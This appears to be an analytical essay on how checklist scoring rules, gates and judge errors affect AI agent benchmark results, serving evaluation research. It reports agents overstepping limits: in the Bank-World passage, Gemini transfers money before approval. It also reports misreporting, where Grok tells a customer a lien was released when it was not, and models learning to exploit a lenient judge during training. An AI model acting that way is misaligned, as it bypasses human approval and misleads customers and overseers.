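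A small pilot on another of these tasks suggests that some agents may skip a step because they don't realise it is part of the job, though its eight runs are too few to prove much. Two models created a required work item in all four runs when the prompt listed the outcomes the bank needed, and in none of four runs when it didn't. They got the finances right every time.

### Mandatory items and critical ones

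Only some mandatory items are critical, and the approval rules in *Bank-World* include both critical and non-critical ones. In nine of the multi-turn tasks, agents had to get approval before certain payments, transfers, loan draws and fee waivers. They carried out such actions in 255 attempts, and in 41 of these (16%) they did so without first getting a matching approval.

In one attempt, Gemini had approval to release $43,650 from a reserve. It found evidence that supported $51,800, asked for a new approval, saw that the request was still pending, and transferred the larger amount anyway. The manager approved the request three minutes later, so the final balance was correct. But an agent that moves money before it has approval is dangerous to leave unsupervised. With the benchmark's weights and no gate, this attempt could have scored as much as 79%.

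In five other attempts, GPT-6.1 Sol paid off a truck loan with $20.47 less than the manager had approved. It paid the correct payoff amount, but the approval was for an exact sum, so all five attempts scored zero. The bank may well want agents to pay the exact sum approved, but the difference doesn't seem to have harmed anyone.

The same truck sale shows how little a false report can lower an averaged score. The agent had to tell the customer the status of the bank's lien, its legal claim on the truck. In one attempt, Grok said the bank had released the lien, when Grok had only asked another department to sign the release. A customer who believed this might promise a buyer a clean title before the bank had released one. Opus allocated the money correctly in all eight attempts but passed the item on the title's status in only four. The items about the title carry so little weight that an attempt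 failing one could still score at least 96% under an ungated average.

### A missed school pickup

The safety items from Koc and colleagues are another way to look for serious misses. Among the tasks they plan to release, agents failed the safety item on the child's school pickup most often, in 79.5% of attempts. The plan has to cover the pickup, between 3:45 and 4:10 p.m., and arrange a backup in time. If it can't, the user must not take a work call.

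Some of the failed plans handled the pickup badly, and others never mentioned it. The result could be the same for a parent who relied on either kind. As with the missing backup in the migration, a plan can look complete and still leave out the one arrangement that protects someone.

The researchers judge that an answer fails six of the ten most-failed safety items in that group if it ignores the issue the item covers. Another of the six requires the agent to leave out a screenshot showing a bank upload token, and agents failed it in 99 attempts. The six items account for 63% of the failures among the ten, though some of those failures will have come from handling the issue badly rather than ignoring it.

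Averages make failed safety items hard to see. Agents passed individual safety items 94.0% of the time, but 15.7% of all attempts failed at least one. On a checklist of 5 to 13 items, an attempt whose only failure was one safety item would have a pass ratio of 80% to 92%.

The one in ten otherwise correct attempts that failed on safety therefore probably had high averages. It is less clear how many of those failures were critical, because the researchers did not measure harm. The safety label covers recommending a duplicate freight payment, which could cost money, but also failing to ask a clinic to confirm a morning appointment. The true failure rate could also be lower or higher than one in ten, because when people rechecked a sample of verdicts, they confirmed only 10 of 17 safety failures and rejected 3 of 84 passes.

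Some critical failures come with middling scores instead, as they did in *KWBench*, and few readers would trust those answers anyway.

### How many high scores hide a critical failure

The most useful figure would be the share of high-scoring attempts that failed a critical item. The single-turn results in *Bank-World* give a rough upper limit on that share if we treat mandatory items as critical. Suppose a bank ignored the gate and accepted every attempt that scored at least 80%. It would accept all 339 attempts that met every requirement and none with the wrong main decision, since those can score at most 65%. Any accepted attempt that failed a mandatory item would therefore be among the 173 with unfinished actions.

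If all 173 qualified, they would make up about a third of the 512 accepted attempts. The real share could be far lower, because an agent that leaves an action unfinished may also lose points for its handoff or status report. Readers could calculate the share only if a benchmark published each attempt's ungated score and its failed items, sorted by severity.

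## Does the choice of rule change which agent comes out ahead?

An average can overstate how often agents finish their work and still rank them correctly. If every agent's score is too high by about the same amount, the best agent still comes first, and someone who only has to pick one could use any rule. The opposing view is that the ranking depends on the rule, because agents have different habits and each rule favors different ones. An agent that does nearly everything but always forgets to name its sources will do well on the pass ratio and badly on the all-must-pass rule. An agent that either finishes a task or gets lost early will do relatively better on the all-must-pass rule.

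### Why weights often matter little

Researchers asked a similar question about prediction formulas in the 1970s. Howard Wainer argued in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (1976) that giving every predictor the same weight usually predicts almost as accurately as fitting the best weights to the data. Robyn Dawes found in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that equal weights worked well on several real problems, such as predicting graduate students' grades. When predictors rise and fall together, most sensible weightings rank people in much the same order.

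The same arithmetic applies to checklists. The ten migration items have weights of 10, 3 or 1. If all ten have the same pass rate and are independent, the correlation between the pass ratio and the weighted score is only 0.69. That correlation rises to 0.91 if the correlation between every pair of items is 0.3, and to 0.95 if it is 0.5.

This result assumes that an agent that passes one item is more likely to pass the others. That assumption can fail for safeguards, because an agent short of time may have to choose between making the backup and finishing the other items. The result also covers only weighted sums, not gates or the all-must-pass rule, which multiply verdicts.

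Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, tested the effect of weights on AI checklists. They kept the items and verdicts fixed and combined the verdicts in four ways. The simplest weighted each item by an importance score from 1 to 5. The others used a different weighting formula, grouped the items into a tree and averaged branch by branch, or did both. They then checked how often the higher-scoring answer in a pair was the preferred one. The four schemes agreed with the preferences 72.2% to 73.2% of the time with one model as judge, and 71.3% to 73.3% with another. The largest difference between two schemes was about 29 of 1,500 pairs.

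This supports Wainer and Dawes, but the test was narrow. All four schemes are weighted averages, and Qian and colleagues did not try equal weights, a gate or the all-must-pass rule. Two schemes can also have the same overall agreement while choosing different answers on many pairs, if the gains and losses cancel out.

### Clustered and scattered misses

The pass ratio and the all-must-pass rule can rank two agents differently even when every item is equally important. Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks with ten items per task. One agent's misses are scattered, with one item missed on each of eight tasks. The other's are clustered, with five items missed on each of three tasks and none on the other seven.

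| Rule | Agent with scattered misses | Agent with clustered misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pass ratio | 92% | 85% |
| All-must-pass | 20% | 70% |
| Gate, if only the clustered misses include critical items | 92% | 70% |
| Gate, if only the scattered misses are critical | 20% | 85% |

The pass ratio and the all-must-pass rule rank two agents in opposite orders when the agent that fails more tasks loses so much less on each failed task that its average pass ratio is still higher. A gate can agree with either rule, depending on which items the agents missed.

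*FinFIRST*, the set of 123 financial search tasks, has a real pair like this. Wang and colleagues scored 15 models three ways on the same verdicts:

| Agent's model | Pass ratio | Weighted score | Tasks passed in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.59% | 87.61% | 69.11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.45% | 85.92% | 71.54% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.89% | 76.75% | 44.72% |
| Ling-3.0-Flash-Fin | 75.89% | 75.07% | 52.85% |

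Gemini 3.7 Flash and Ling, a finance model from the organisation that built the benchmark, each passed 532 of the 701 items. Gemini's 169 misses fell on 68 tasks and Ling's on 58, so Ling passed every item on ten more tasks. The pass ratio gives a tie, the weights put Gemini ahead, and the all-must-pass rule puts Ling ahead.

The two models seem to work differently. On the 118 questions where the answer could be separated from the evidence for it, Gemini got 78 answers right and Ling 70, but 27 of Gemini's correct answers lacked part of the required evidence, compared with seven of Ling's. Someone who wants only the figure might prefer Gemini, while someone who has to defend it to a client would probably prefer Ling. The difference in evidence is too large to attribute to chance. The ten-task difference in full passes is less certain, because each model ran each task only once.

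Missing outputs explain the change at the top of the table. Opus leads Sol on the pass ratio and the weighted score, but Sol fully passed 88 tasks and Opus 85. Sol produced no output on six tasks and Opus on one, and the researchers marked every item on those tasks as failed. Sol's six blanks lowered its total by about 34 items but by at most six full passes. If the blank tasks had checklists of average length, Sol passed about 90% of the items on the tasks it answered and Opus about 88%, so Sol would have led on both measures without the blanks. The order therefore depends on how missing outputs are scored, and a lead of three tasks is too small to show which model is better.

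Across all 15 models, the three rules produce similar rankings. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, is about 0.96 between the pass ratio and the all-must-pass rule, and about 0.95 between the pass ratio and the weighted score. The weights moved GLM-5.3-Flash the furthest, from fifth to ninth, but several models in that part of the table are within a few points of one another.

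### From seventeenth place to eighth

In *Everyday Bench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a mean score with a pass rate on 77 everyday tasks, such as choosing a product or planning a trip. A judge scored each part of the result from 1 to 5. An attempt passed if its weighted score was at least 85% and no part scored below 3. Across 19 combinations of model and harness, the rank correlation between the mean score and the pass rate was 0.902.

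One combination, GPT-6 Sol in the Qwen Code harness, ranked seventeenth by mean score but eighth by pass rate. It scored at least 75% on just over half of its tasks, a higher share than eight other combinations, but only two had a lower mean. Its worst attempts must have scored very low. This may be because an output in the wrong format gets zero on every part, which lowers the mean a lot but counts as only one failure.

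The pass rate is better for judging how often this agent delivers good work, and the mean is better for judging how bad its failures are. A user who can rerun a failed task may not mind a blank file, but someone who needs the result by morning might mind it a great deal.

The correlation falls to 0.753 if a pass requires 95%. Only 7.4% of attempts pass at that level and two combinations have no passes, so much of the ranking depends on a few tasks. The lower correlation therefore may not mean that the rules disagree more. Even at 85%, eighth and tenth place are only two tasks apart.

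The minimum of 3 on every part works like a gate, but removing it let through only five more of the 1,463 attempts. An attempt with a 2 on one of the four equally weighted parts reaches the 85% threshold only if the other three are perfect, so the threshold already excludes nearly every attempt that the minimum would exclude. A gate would have more effect on a long checklist, where one failure barely lowers the average.

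### One task behind a reversal

The ranking of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon on the single-turn tasks in *Bank-World* depends on the measure. Gemini has the higher mean score, 0.513 to 0.438, but Opus has more full passes, 84 to 77 out of 200. An attempt that fails a mandatory item scores zero under both measures, so they differ only on attempts that pass every mandatory item but miss another item. Gemini had 28 of those and Opus had four.

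One task accounts for the whole difference in full passes. In a task on reimbursements for hail damage, Opus passed all eight attempts and Gemini passed one. Gemini's other seven attempts each lost only about a tenth of the score, so its mean on the task was 0.912. Without this task, both models would have 76 full passes.

In another task, the agents had to update a financing file and pay suppliers the authorised instalments. Gemini passed once and Opus never did, but Gemini's mean score was 0.939 and Opus's was 0.116. Seven of Gemini's attempts lost only the 7% for conduct, because they dropped a fact from an earlier review note. Opus dropped it too, and in five attempts it also overpaid the suppliers by $21,320. Here the gate followed by an average describes the work much better than the all-must-pass rule.

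The overall reversal is well within sampling error, since the 95% intervals for the two means overlap almost completely. Gemini's tendency to finish the main work but miss something smaller is more consistent. In the multi-turn tasks, it had 31 partly credited attempts, while GPT-6.1 Sol had three. Gemini again led Sol on the mean, 0.510 to 0.439, but trailed it on full passes, 73 to 85. *Bank-World* treats the multi-turn differences as inconclusive. It also doesn't rank the models without the gate, so its results can't show whether gating changes the order.

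### A better handoff or a worse one

The clearest reversal is between two methods rather than two models. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when one model takes over another's unfinished work. On 739 tasks with 8 to 17 items each, the new model received either the last part of the earlier transcript or a structured note of the same length. The note listed the relevant facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work.

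For five of the six models, the note raised both the average pass ratio and the number of full passes. Kimi K2 was the exception:

| What Kimi received | Average pass ratio | Tasks passed in full | Average pass ratio on failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent transcript | 82.78% | 27.5% | 76% |
| Structured note | 79.45% | 36.5% | 68% |

The last column follows from the other two. With the note, Kimi completed 67 more tasks but scored lower on the ones it failed. A developer would keep the transcript if they used the average, but switch to the note if they counted completed tasks.

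The increase in full passes is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from 5.1 to 12.8 percentage points. The average fell because Kimi lost 9.4 points on tool-calling tasks, a loss that also persisted when the researchers resampled the tasks. The note raised Kimi's average on conversational tasks by 6.1 points. A developer could therefore use notes for conversations and investigate what went wrong with the tools, a plan that neither overall score would suggest.

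The choice of rule did not change which agent came first. GPT-5.4 had the highest average score and the highest completion rate with the transcript, with the note and with the full history. With the note, it averaged 92.76% but completed only 52.1% of tasks, so the average is much too high to use as an estimate of how often it completed a task.

Lower down, some models changed places. With the full history, Claude Sonnet 5 fell from second on the average to fourth on full passes, while Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite rose from fifth to third. But only about 13 tasks out of 739 separated them on full passes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

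### Changing the items instead of the rule

Li and colleagues also kept the all-must-pass rule and added one requirement, that the model report an order's status correctly. For five of the six models, the note's advantage in full passes became a disadvantage. With Claude Sonnet 5, a gain of 9.1 points became a loss of 9.9. The case for using notes therefore depended heavily on leaving out that one item. The evidence doesn't show that notes are generally worse under the longer checklist, because only one of the five losses, for Qwen 3.5 Plus, is clearly outside sampling error. Under the pass ratio, adding an item to a ten-item list could change a task's score by at most about ten points.

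Koc and colleagues removed items instead. They rescored their everyday tasks without the items on naming sources and those on outdated information, and the Codex harness rose from fourth to first:

| Harness | Full passes, original items | Full passes, both kinds removed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 45.2% | 61.2% |
| Pi | 45.2% | 61.9% |
| Hermes | 45.1% | 61.8% |
| Codex | 45.0% | 62.7% |
| Claude Code | 42.9% | 59.7% |

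Only 0.2 points separated the first four harnesses before the change, so Codex, in fourth, was effectively tied for first. Its rise in rank therefore makes the change look larger than it was. Afterwards it led Pi by 0.8 points and OpenClaw by 1.5. The pass rate for one model in one harness typically varied by about 2 points between repeated runs. Averaging three runs for each of 11 models reduces that to roughly a third of a point per harness, so Codex's lead over OpenClaw is probably more than run-to-run noise. That lead may not hold on a different set of 100 tasks.

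The models were further apart, and their order barely changed. Removing the items raised their pass rates by 8.5 to 23.5 points, but none of the 12 models moved more than one place. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which started half a point apart, swapped second and third. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro also swapped, with Sonnet going from 2.5 points ahead to 1.5 behind.

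## How grading errors and small samples act on each rule

A gap of a point or two between harnesses, like those on Koc and colleagues' everyday tasks, could come from a few wrong verdicts or a lucky choice of tasks. A judge can mark a satisfied item as missed (a false fail) or a missed item as satisfied (a false pass). Gates and the all-must-pass rule expose a missing backup because they let one verdict decide the score, but this also means that one wrong verdict can make the score badly wrong.

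### False fails on a flawless attempt

Suppose an agent satisfies every item, and the judge wrongly fails each one with probability e, independently of the others. The judge gets any one item right with probability 1 − e, so the chance that all k items pass is:

P(full pass) = (1 − e)ᵏ

| Items that must all pass | e = 1% | e = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% |
| 6 | 94% | 74% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% |
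| 22 | 80% | 32% |
| 71 | 49% | 3% |

The migration checklist has ten items. On *sudo L7*, the set of staff-level coding tasks, the median checklist has 22 items, but only about six per task can fail an attempt. The last row is the average checklist length in the *MKA* benchmark (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), which has 200 professional tasks involving blueprints, scans and charts. *MKA* scores attempts with a weighted average. If it used the all-must-pass rule instead, a judge that wrongly failed one satisfied item in a hundred would fail half of all perfect attempts.

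These errors lower the pass ratio only slightly. With e = 5%, a perfect attempt averages 95% however long the checklist is. Severity weights give the same average, but the effect of a single error depends on the item. With weights of 10, 3 and 1, a false fail on the backup lowers the score by 40 points, and one on the length of the summary lowers it by 4. A gate on the backup alone wrongly fails 5% of perfect attempts, and adding minor items doesn't change that.

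### How often judges are wrong

Several benchmarks have compared their judges' verdicts with people's, item by item. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which tests whether agents learn from experience, did this on 60 submissions.

| Benchmark | Judge matched people on | Items per checklist |
|---|---|---|
| *Continual Learning Exam* | 96.9% of 732 verdicts | 12 (average in the sample) |
| Singh and colleagues | 96.2% of verdicts on 50 tasks | 71 (average) |
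| Koc and colleagues | 89.9% of 278 verdicts | 7.5 (median) |
| *iOSWorld* | 86% of 1,094 verdicts | 8.4 (average) |
| Heiner and colleagues | 85–86% of 293 verdicts | 22 (median) |

The type of item explains some of the spread. Singh and colleagues' items state the expected value and the tolerance, so the judge only has to compare, and three experts grading the same work agreed with one another 99.8% of the time. Heiner and colleagues ask, for example, whether the agent pointed out a risk. A second engineer agreed with the first on 85% of those verdicts, no more often than the models did. When two engineers disagree that much, some of the judge's apparent errors come from unclear items. The true agreement may also be lower, because both engineers saw the models' verdict whenever the models were unanimous. The study tested three candidate judges but not the one that produces the published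 scores.

In *iOSWorld*, the phone benchmark, the judge made no errors on 27 items about taps and selections, but it disagreed with people on 15% of items about what the agent reported. Its mistakes were fairly balanced, with 79 false passes and 69 false fails.

A larger model is not always a better judge. When GPT-5.4 regraded 128 *iOSWorld* attempts, it passed 20.3% of them, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, the benchmark's regular judge, passed 39.1%. GPT-5.4 wrongly failed 27 attempts and wrongly passed one. Anyone comparing agents graded by different judges could mistake such a gap for a difference between the agents.

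The way a judge combines evidence can also cause errors. An alternative *iOSWorld* judge looked at each screenshot separately and counted an item as satisfied if any screenshot seemed to show it. Its average score was 0.83, compared with 0.70 from human graders, and false passes rose to 188. If each screenshot had a 1% chance of producing a false pass, an unmet item would have a 29% chance of passing in a run of 34 screenshots. The researchers rejected this design for their published scores.

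Many grading errors can leave a ranking of agents by average score almost unchanged. In *RubricAtlas* (2026), a benchmark of research reports, two judges agreed on only 85.4% of 81,469 verdicts, and one scored reports 8 points lower on average. Yet of the 36 pairs of agents that the first judge separated by more than a point, the second reversed only one. A judge that is equally strict with every agent lowers all the scores without changing their order, but the lower scores would still matter a great deal to a company with a release threshold of 80%.

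### Why errors compound less than the formula suggests

The formula assumes that errors are independent. With a 5% false-fail rate on each of ten items, independent errors would fail 40% of perfect attempts. That share would be 5% if the false fails always fell on the same attempts and 50% if no attempt ever had more than one, so independence is close to the worst case.

*iOSWorld* allows a rough test of whether grading errors are independent. Its judge wrongly failed about 9% of the items that people considered satisfied. With 8.4 items per task, independent errors at that rate would fail more than half of the flawless attempts, but the judge failed only eight of the roughly 50 attempts that people passed, or about one in six. The test is rough because the judge gives its overall verdict separately instead of multiplying the item verdicts, though the two methods produce pass rates within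 about two points of each other.

*Bank-World*, the benchmark of banking tasks, had two models grade the same attempts:

| Tasks | Agreement on items | Agreement on full passes |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | 97.0% | 97.8% |
| Multi-turn | 96.4% | 98.6% |

The models graded 4,648 single-turn items across 800 attempts, or about six per attempt. If their disagreements were independent, they would have differed on at least one item in about 16% of attempts, but they differed on the final outcome in only 2.2%.

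Only about 18 outcomes differed between the two judges, partly because 461 of the 800 attempts did not earn a full pass, and failing another item doesn't change the outcome of an attempt that has already failed. Programs also decided some of the requirements for both judges, so the two started from many of the same failures. The disagreements seem to have clustered in flawed work as well. Half-finished work is probably harder to judge than work that is plainly complete. If the disagreements had been spread evenly, about 55 of the 339 full passes would have changed.

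Two judges can agree on most full passes and still disagree at a gate. When Claude Opus 5.5 replaced GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge of the multi-turn tasks, Gemini's mean score rose from 0.510 to 0.571, enough to overtake Opus at 0.566. Only about 11 full-pass outcomes changed across all four models. Even if all 11 had turned Gemini's zeros into full passes, its mean would have risen by less than 0.06. Some attempts must therefore have gained partial credit, most likely because the new judge passed a mandatory item that the old one had failed.

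Agreement between models is also weak evidence that they are right, and some judges are less consistent than these. Koc and colleagues regraded 40 unchanged submissions several times under the all-must-pass rule, and six received both a pass and a fail. *Bank-World*'s repeat test found two changed outcomes in 64, which is more reassuring, although it graded each attempt only twice. The formula is better treated as a warning about long checklists than as a forecast.

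### False passes at a gate

Attempt A skipped the backup and did everything else. If the judge wrongly marks the backup as done, A's pass ratio rises from 90% to 100%, but its score under a gate or the all-must-pass rule jumps from 0 to 100%. With a 10% chance of a false pass, one in ten attempts like A would pass the gate with a perfect score.

The all-must-pass rule is much more reliable when an attempt misses several items. Attempt B missed three, so it would pass only if the grader wrongly passed all three. If each false pass has a 10% chance and the errors are independent, that happens once in a thousand attempts. The strict rules are therefore weakest against a single omission in otherwise perfect work, which is the case that makes people want a gate.

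*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of grading errors in training, concludes that most errors by checklist judges are false passes. It reports that a weak judge had 10.3% false passes and 6.8% false fails on medical checklists, and 19.8% false passes and 4.4% false fails on science checklists. Training makes this worse, because a model learns to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts. Under a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited items that were wrong grew from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend under a strong judge.

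*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes such errors on agents' work, including two in which the judge found some evidence of compliance and stopped looking. One item required an agent to merge repetitive tests. GPT-5.4 saw that the agent had merged some and passed the item without noticing others the agent had left alone. Another judge passed an item that required the agent to read files before editing them, on the grounds that the agent had just created the file.

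Koc and colleagues' judge passed 12 of the 76 items that people failed, or 16%. That figure probably understates how often the judge misses safety failures, because the researchers sampled passes and fails separately and the safety sample held far more fails than usual. In the full benchmark, 94% of safety verdicts are passes. If people rejected 3 in 84 passes and confirmed 10 in 17 fails, as in the sample, 1,000 typical safety verdicts would include about 34 false passes and 35 correct fails, so the judge would miss about half of the real failures. Even a low error rate among passes lets many failures through when nearly every verdict is a pass. The true share missed could be anywhere from about a sixth to almost three quarters, because the sample contains only three rejected passes.

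Judges also don't seem to be more reliable on the items that matter most. Rao and Callison-Burch compared two model judges on 2,793 verdicts about research reports. The judges agreed on 80.8% of the highest-weight items, 80.9% of the middle-weight items and 74.2% of the lowest-weight items. A skipped safeguard may be even harder to judge, since the judges in Fox and colleagues' tests were much worse at spotting omissions than errors in the text.

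### How many tasks a comparison needs

A benchmark samples the tasks an agent might face, so even with perfect verdicts its score would vary with the tasks chosen. For a pass rate p over n independent tasks, the 95% interval is about ±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At a 50% pass rate on 60 tasks, that is ±12.7 points. If the agent's pass ratios on the same tasks had a standard deviation of 25 points, the interval for their average would be ±6.3 points. The pass-or-fail score would need 240 tasks, four times as many, to be as precise.

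Telling two agents apart can take fewer extra tasks than that, especially if both are strong, because the all-must-pass rule may widen the gap between their scores.

Repeated attempts help less than new tasks. Heiner and colleagues ran each model three times on 60 tasks, for 180 attempts. If every task were equally hard for a model and its attempts were independent, the interval at a 50% pass rate would be ±7.3 points. If the three attempts on a task always had the same result, they would be worth no more than one, and the interval would be ±12.7. The truth lies somewhere between, and a comparison of two models needs a wider margin than either:

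| Comparison | Gap | Gap needed, optimistic | Gap needed, conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 over Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.0 | under 17.3 | 17.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 over GPT-6.1 Sol | 12.2 | 10.0 | 17.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 over Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.1 | 10.3 | over 10.3 |

Only the first gap is clearly real. Of the 171 pairs of models on the leaderboard, 78 are far enough apart to pass the conservative test. All the models attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison could be more precise, but the leaderboard doesn't publish per-task results.

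Partial credit after a gate may not restore much precision. On *Bank-World*'s 25 single-turn tasks, the interval for Opus's mean score ran from 0.282 to 0.596, and the interval for its full-pass rate ran from 26.5% to 58.0%. Both are about 31 points wide. More than half of Opus's attempts scored zero at the gate, so most of the variation was still between scores of zero and nearly full scores.

Grading errors make the problem worse by shrinking the measured difference between agents. Suppose two agents truly complete 50% and 60% of tasks, but false fails remove 40% of their full passes, as in the ten-item example. The published rates would be 30% and 36%, and an evaluator would need about two and a half times as many tasks to detect the difference as with error-free grading.

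### A second opinion on critical items

The cheapest place for extra judging is on the items that can fail an attempt by themselves. In *sudo L7*, a second verdict on each of the 374 gating items would add 29% to the number of verdicts instead of doubling it. What it gains depends on how the evaluator settles disagreements. With 5% false fails, 10% false passes and independent errors, the options are:

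| Verdicts on one critical item | False fails | False passes |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 5% | 10% |
| Two judges, and both must pass it | 9.8% | 1% |
| Two judges, and either can pass it | 0.3% | 19% |
| Majority of three | 0.7% | 2.8% |

For a backup, requiring both judges to pass the item makes sense, because the company may lose its records if an attempt is wrongly passed, whereas a wrongly failed attempt just means someone has to take a second look. *AsymmetryZero* (2026), a framework for turning experts' preferences into tests, uses a strict majority in which a tie fails, so with two judges it also requires both to pass the item.

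Real judges share many of their mistakes, so these figures are optimistic. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took 12 errors that a specialised grading model had made on medical answers, six false passes and six false fails, and checked whether language models repeated them. They did so 16 times, against an expected 8.9, and 13 of those repeats were false passes. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a panel will help least with false passes.

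Running the same judge again helps even less if the judge is consistent, because repetition removes random variation but not the mistakes the judge makes every time. The *Continual Learning Exam* judge gave the same verdict three times on 553 of 556 items, yet it disagreed with people on about 3% of items in the other sample.

Human reviewers can catch some of the remaining grading errors, but the amount of work depends on which verdicts they check. Only 6% of Koc and colleagues' safety verdicts are fails, so reviewing all the fails is practical and might overturn about four in ten of them. To find the false passes, reviewers would have to search roughly 16 times as many verdicts.

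### Checking items with code

A program gives the same verdict every time. *Bank-World* reran 25,952 automatic checks and got the same results. Huang and colleagues had judges score 50 saved attempts at everyday tasks five times each. With the checklist alone, the scores for an attempt had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Adding code checks and checks of cited web pages cut that to 1.4.

For the migration, a program could confirm that a backup existed before the first deletion, restore it and count the records. That would be far better evidence than a model's reading of the log, but such a program takes work to write and can be consistently wrong. Heiner and colleagues cite audits that found tests in popular coding benchmarks rejecting valid solutions and accepting incomplete ones. To guard against this, *Bank-World* has a reference solution for every task, and its author altered actions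 in 141 ways, such as leaving out an approval or changing a payment by one cent. The checks reported a new failure in 120 cases. Of the other 21, eight were duplicates that the simulated bank refused, seven left other valid evidence in place, and six omitted actions that only a model was meant to judge.

### Accepting less than 100%

An evaluator can also allow for an occasional wrong verdict by lowering the pass mark. If a migration passes with nine items out of ten, a perfect attempt survives one false fail. The trouble is that Attempt A also has nine items out of ten. The table assumes 5% false fails, 10% false passes and independent errors:

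| Rule for passing | Perfect attempt passes | Attempt A passes |
|---|---|---|
| All ten items | 60% | 6% |
| Any nine items | 91% | 66% |
| The backup, with no other requirement | 95% | 10% |
| The backup, and at least eight of the other nine | 88% | 9% |

Lowering the pass mark alone lets other items make up for a missing backup again, and two thirds of the attempts without one would pass. Keeping the backup as a gate and relaxing the pass mark only for the other items is much better. Compared with requiring all ten items, this passes 28 more perfect attempts in every hundred and only three more that skipped the backup. It also allows the agent to miss one minor item, which a client who asked for all ten may not accept.

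## Who decides which items are critical, and how reliably?

The backup can act as a gate only if someone has marked it critical. If the checklist's author had marked it minor, Attempt A, which skipped it, would keep its 90%. Gates and weights therefore depend on labels, and two people may label the same item differently.

### The client's own words

The easiest way to label an item is by the verb in the instruction, where "must" makes it mandatory, "should" makes it desirable and "may" makes it optional. This takes no expertise, and the client can hardly object. But clients rarely choose these words with a checklist in mind. A client might use "must" for the log's format and say nothing about a backup. In Koc and colleagues' restaurant task, the user explicitly asked for the source files, although leaving them out harmed nobody.

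For each item, *LifeSearch* separately records whether the request states it, whether it is a must-have or only nice to have, and its weight, from 0 to 1. An unstated item can therefore still be a must-have. The judge receives the must-have label, but the formula uses only the weight, so missing a must-have lowers the score by no more than the weight the annotator gave it.

### An expert's view of the consequences

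Many benchmarks ask an expert what happens if the work fails an item. In *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, an item gets the top weight of +3 if a response without it is "fundamentally flawed or incomplete", and +1 if the item is a nice-to-have detail. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had 182 finance and legal professionals write 19,356 items for 1,100 tasks. For each item, the expert first chose one of six levels, from critically important to critically detrimental, and then a weight within that level's range. Critically important items get 8 to 10, important ones 4 to 7 and slightly important ones 1 to 3. The researchers expected that choosing the level first would make the weights more consistent.

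A second expert then reviewed each finished checklist and agreed with 93.9% of the items. This figure measures whether the items were valid, and an expert can accept an item but still think its weight of 9 should be 5. The 85–86% agreement in *sudo L7* is about verdicts, not severities. There, each task's author writes the checklist, a strong engineer reviews it, and the two take any disagreement to someone more senior. This process probably improves the labels, but it doesn't measure how often two engineers would independently choose the same severity. Poeltl and colleagues likewise had finance experts assign importance levels, and they say the constants in their weighting formula were "set by judgment".

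Few agent benchmarks seem to report how closely raters agree on each item's importance. *AI-Based Thesis Assessment* (2026) measures this by having several thesis supervisors weight the same criteria, then dividing the standard deviation of each criterion's weights by their mean. If three experts weighted the backup at 8, 10 and 12, the result would be 20%. Weights of 1, 2 and 3 for the log format would give 50%, because the spread is larger relative to the mean.

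### Working back from a failure

To find items that would prevent failures, Maloo first listed the errors a model was likely to make on each *KWBench* task. At least three language models then drafted items, and Maloo chose the final ones. The mandatory items were too easy if an answer could contain the predicted errors and still pass them.

This method lets people agree that a failure is serious without agreeing on the ideal answer. It also helps them identify safeguards. For example, an engineer who imagines that the agent deletes the old records and the new database then turns out to be corrupt will soon think of a backup.

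However, one person still decided which items became mandatory. Practitioners reviewed the scenarios, their difficulty and the reasoning behind them, but their review may not have covered the split between mandatory and good-to-have items. Each task also has one mandatory item for facts stated outright in the files, such as figures and names. Maloo includes it because an answer without these facts suggests the model has not read the documents. But a sound analysis that leaves out a stated figure could score zero.

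### A vote on what is essential

A panel can reduce the dependence on one person's opinion. In 1975 C. H. Lawshe proposed the content validity ratio, which measures how far a panel agrees that an item is essential:

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

Here N is the number of people on the panel and n is the number who call the item essential. The ratio is 1 if everyone does, 0 if exactly half do, and −1 if nobody does. For a panel of five:

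| Votes for "essential" | Content validity ratio |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −0.2 |
| 1 | −0.6 |
| 0 | −1 |

Suppose five engineers vote on which items in the migration checklist are essential. If all five choose the backup, its ratio is 1. If four choose the application running on the new database, its ratio is 0.6, and if only one chooses the log format, its ratio is −0.6.

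A narrow majority on such a small panel could easily arise by chance. If all five engineers voted by coin toss, an item would get at least three votes half the time, but all five only 3% of the time. The ratio also doesn't measure how bad a failure would be. All five might call it essential that every record reaches the new database, but someone can recover a missing record if a backup exists.

### Weights that run against importance

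Aich and colleagues used Lawshe's ratio to check whether expert-written checklists gave more weight to the items a panel considered essential. For each of their 60 checklists, they calculated the rank correlation between the items' weights and their ratios, which is positive if heavier items tend to get more "essential" votes. They could not calculate this for 12 checklists because all the items in each had the same number of votes.

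The mean correlation over the other 48 was +0.195, so the weights followed the panel's view only weakly. The correlation was negative on 10 of them, meaning the authors tended to give more weight to items the panel thought less essential.

But the panel was again GPT-5.5 playing five experts, so the result doesn't show that other human experts would disagree with the authors. The authors may sometimes have understood the job better than the model did. Five roles played by one model probably also share blind spots, so their unanimous vote is weaker evidence than one from five people.

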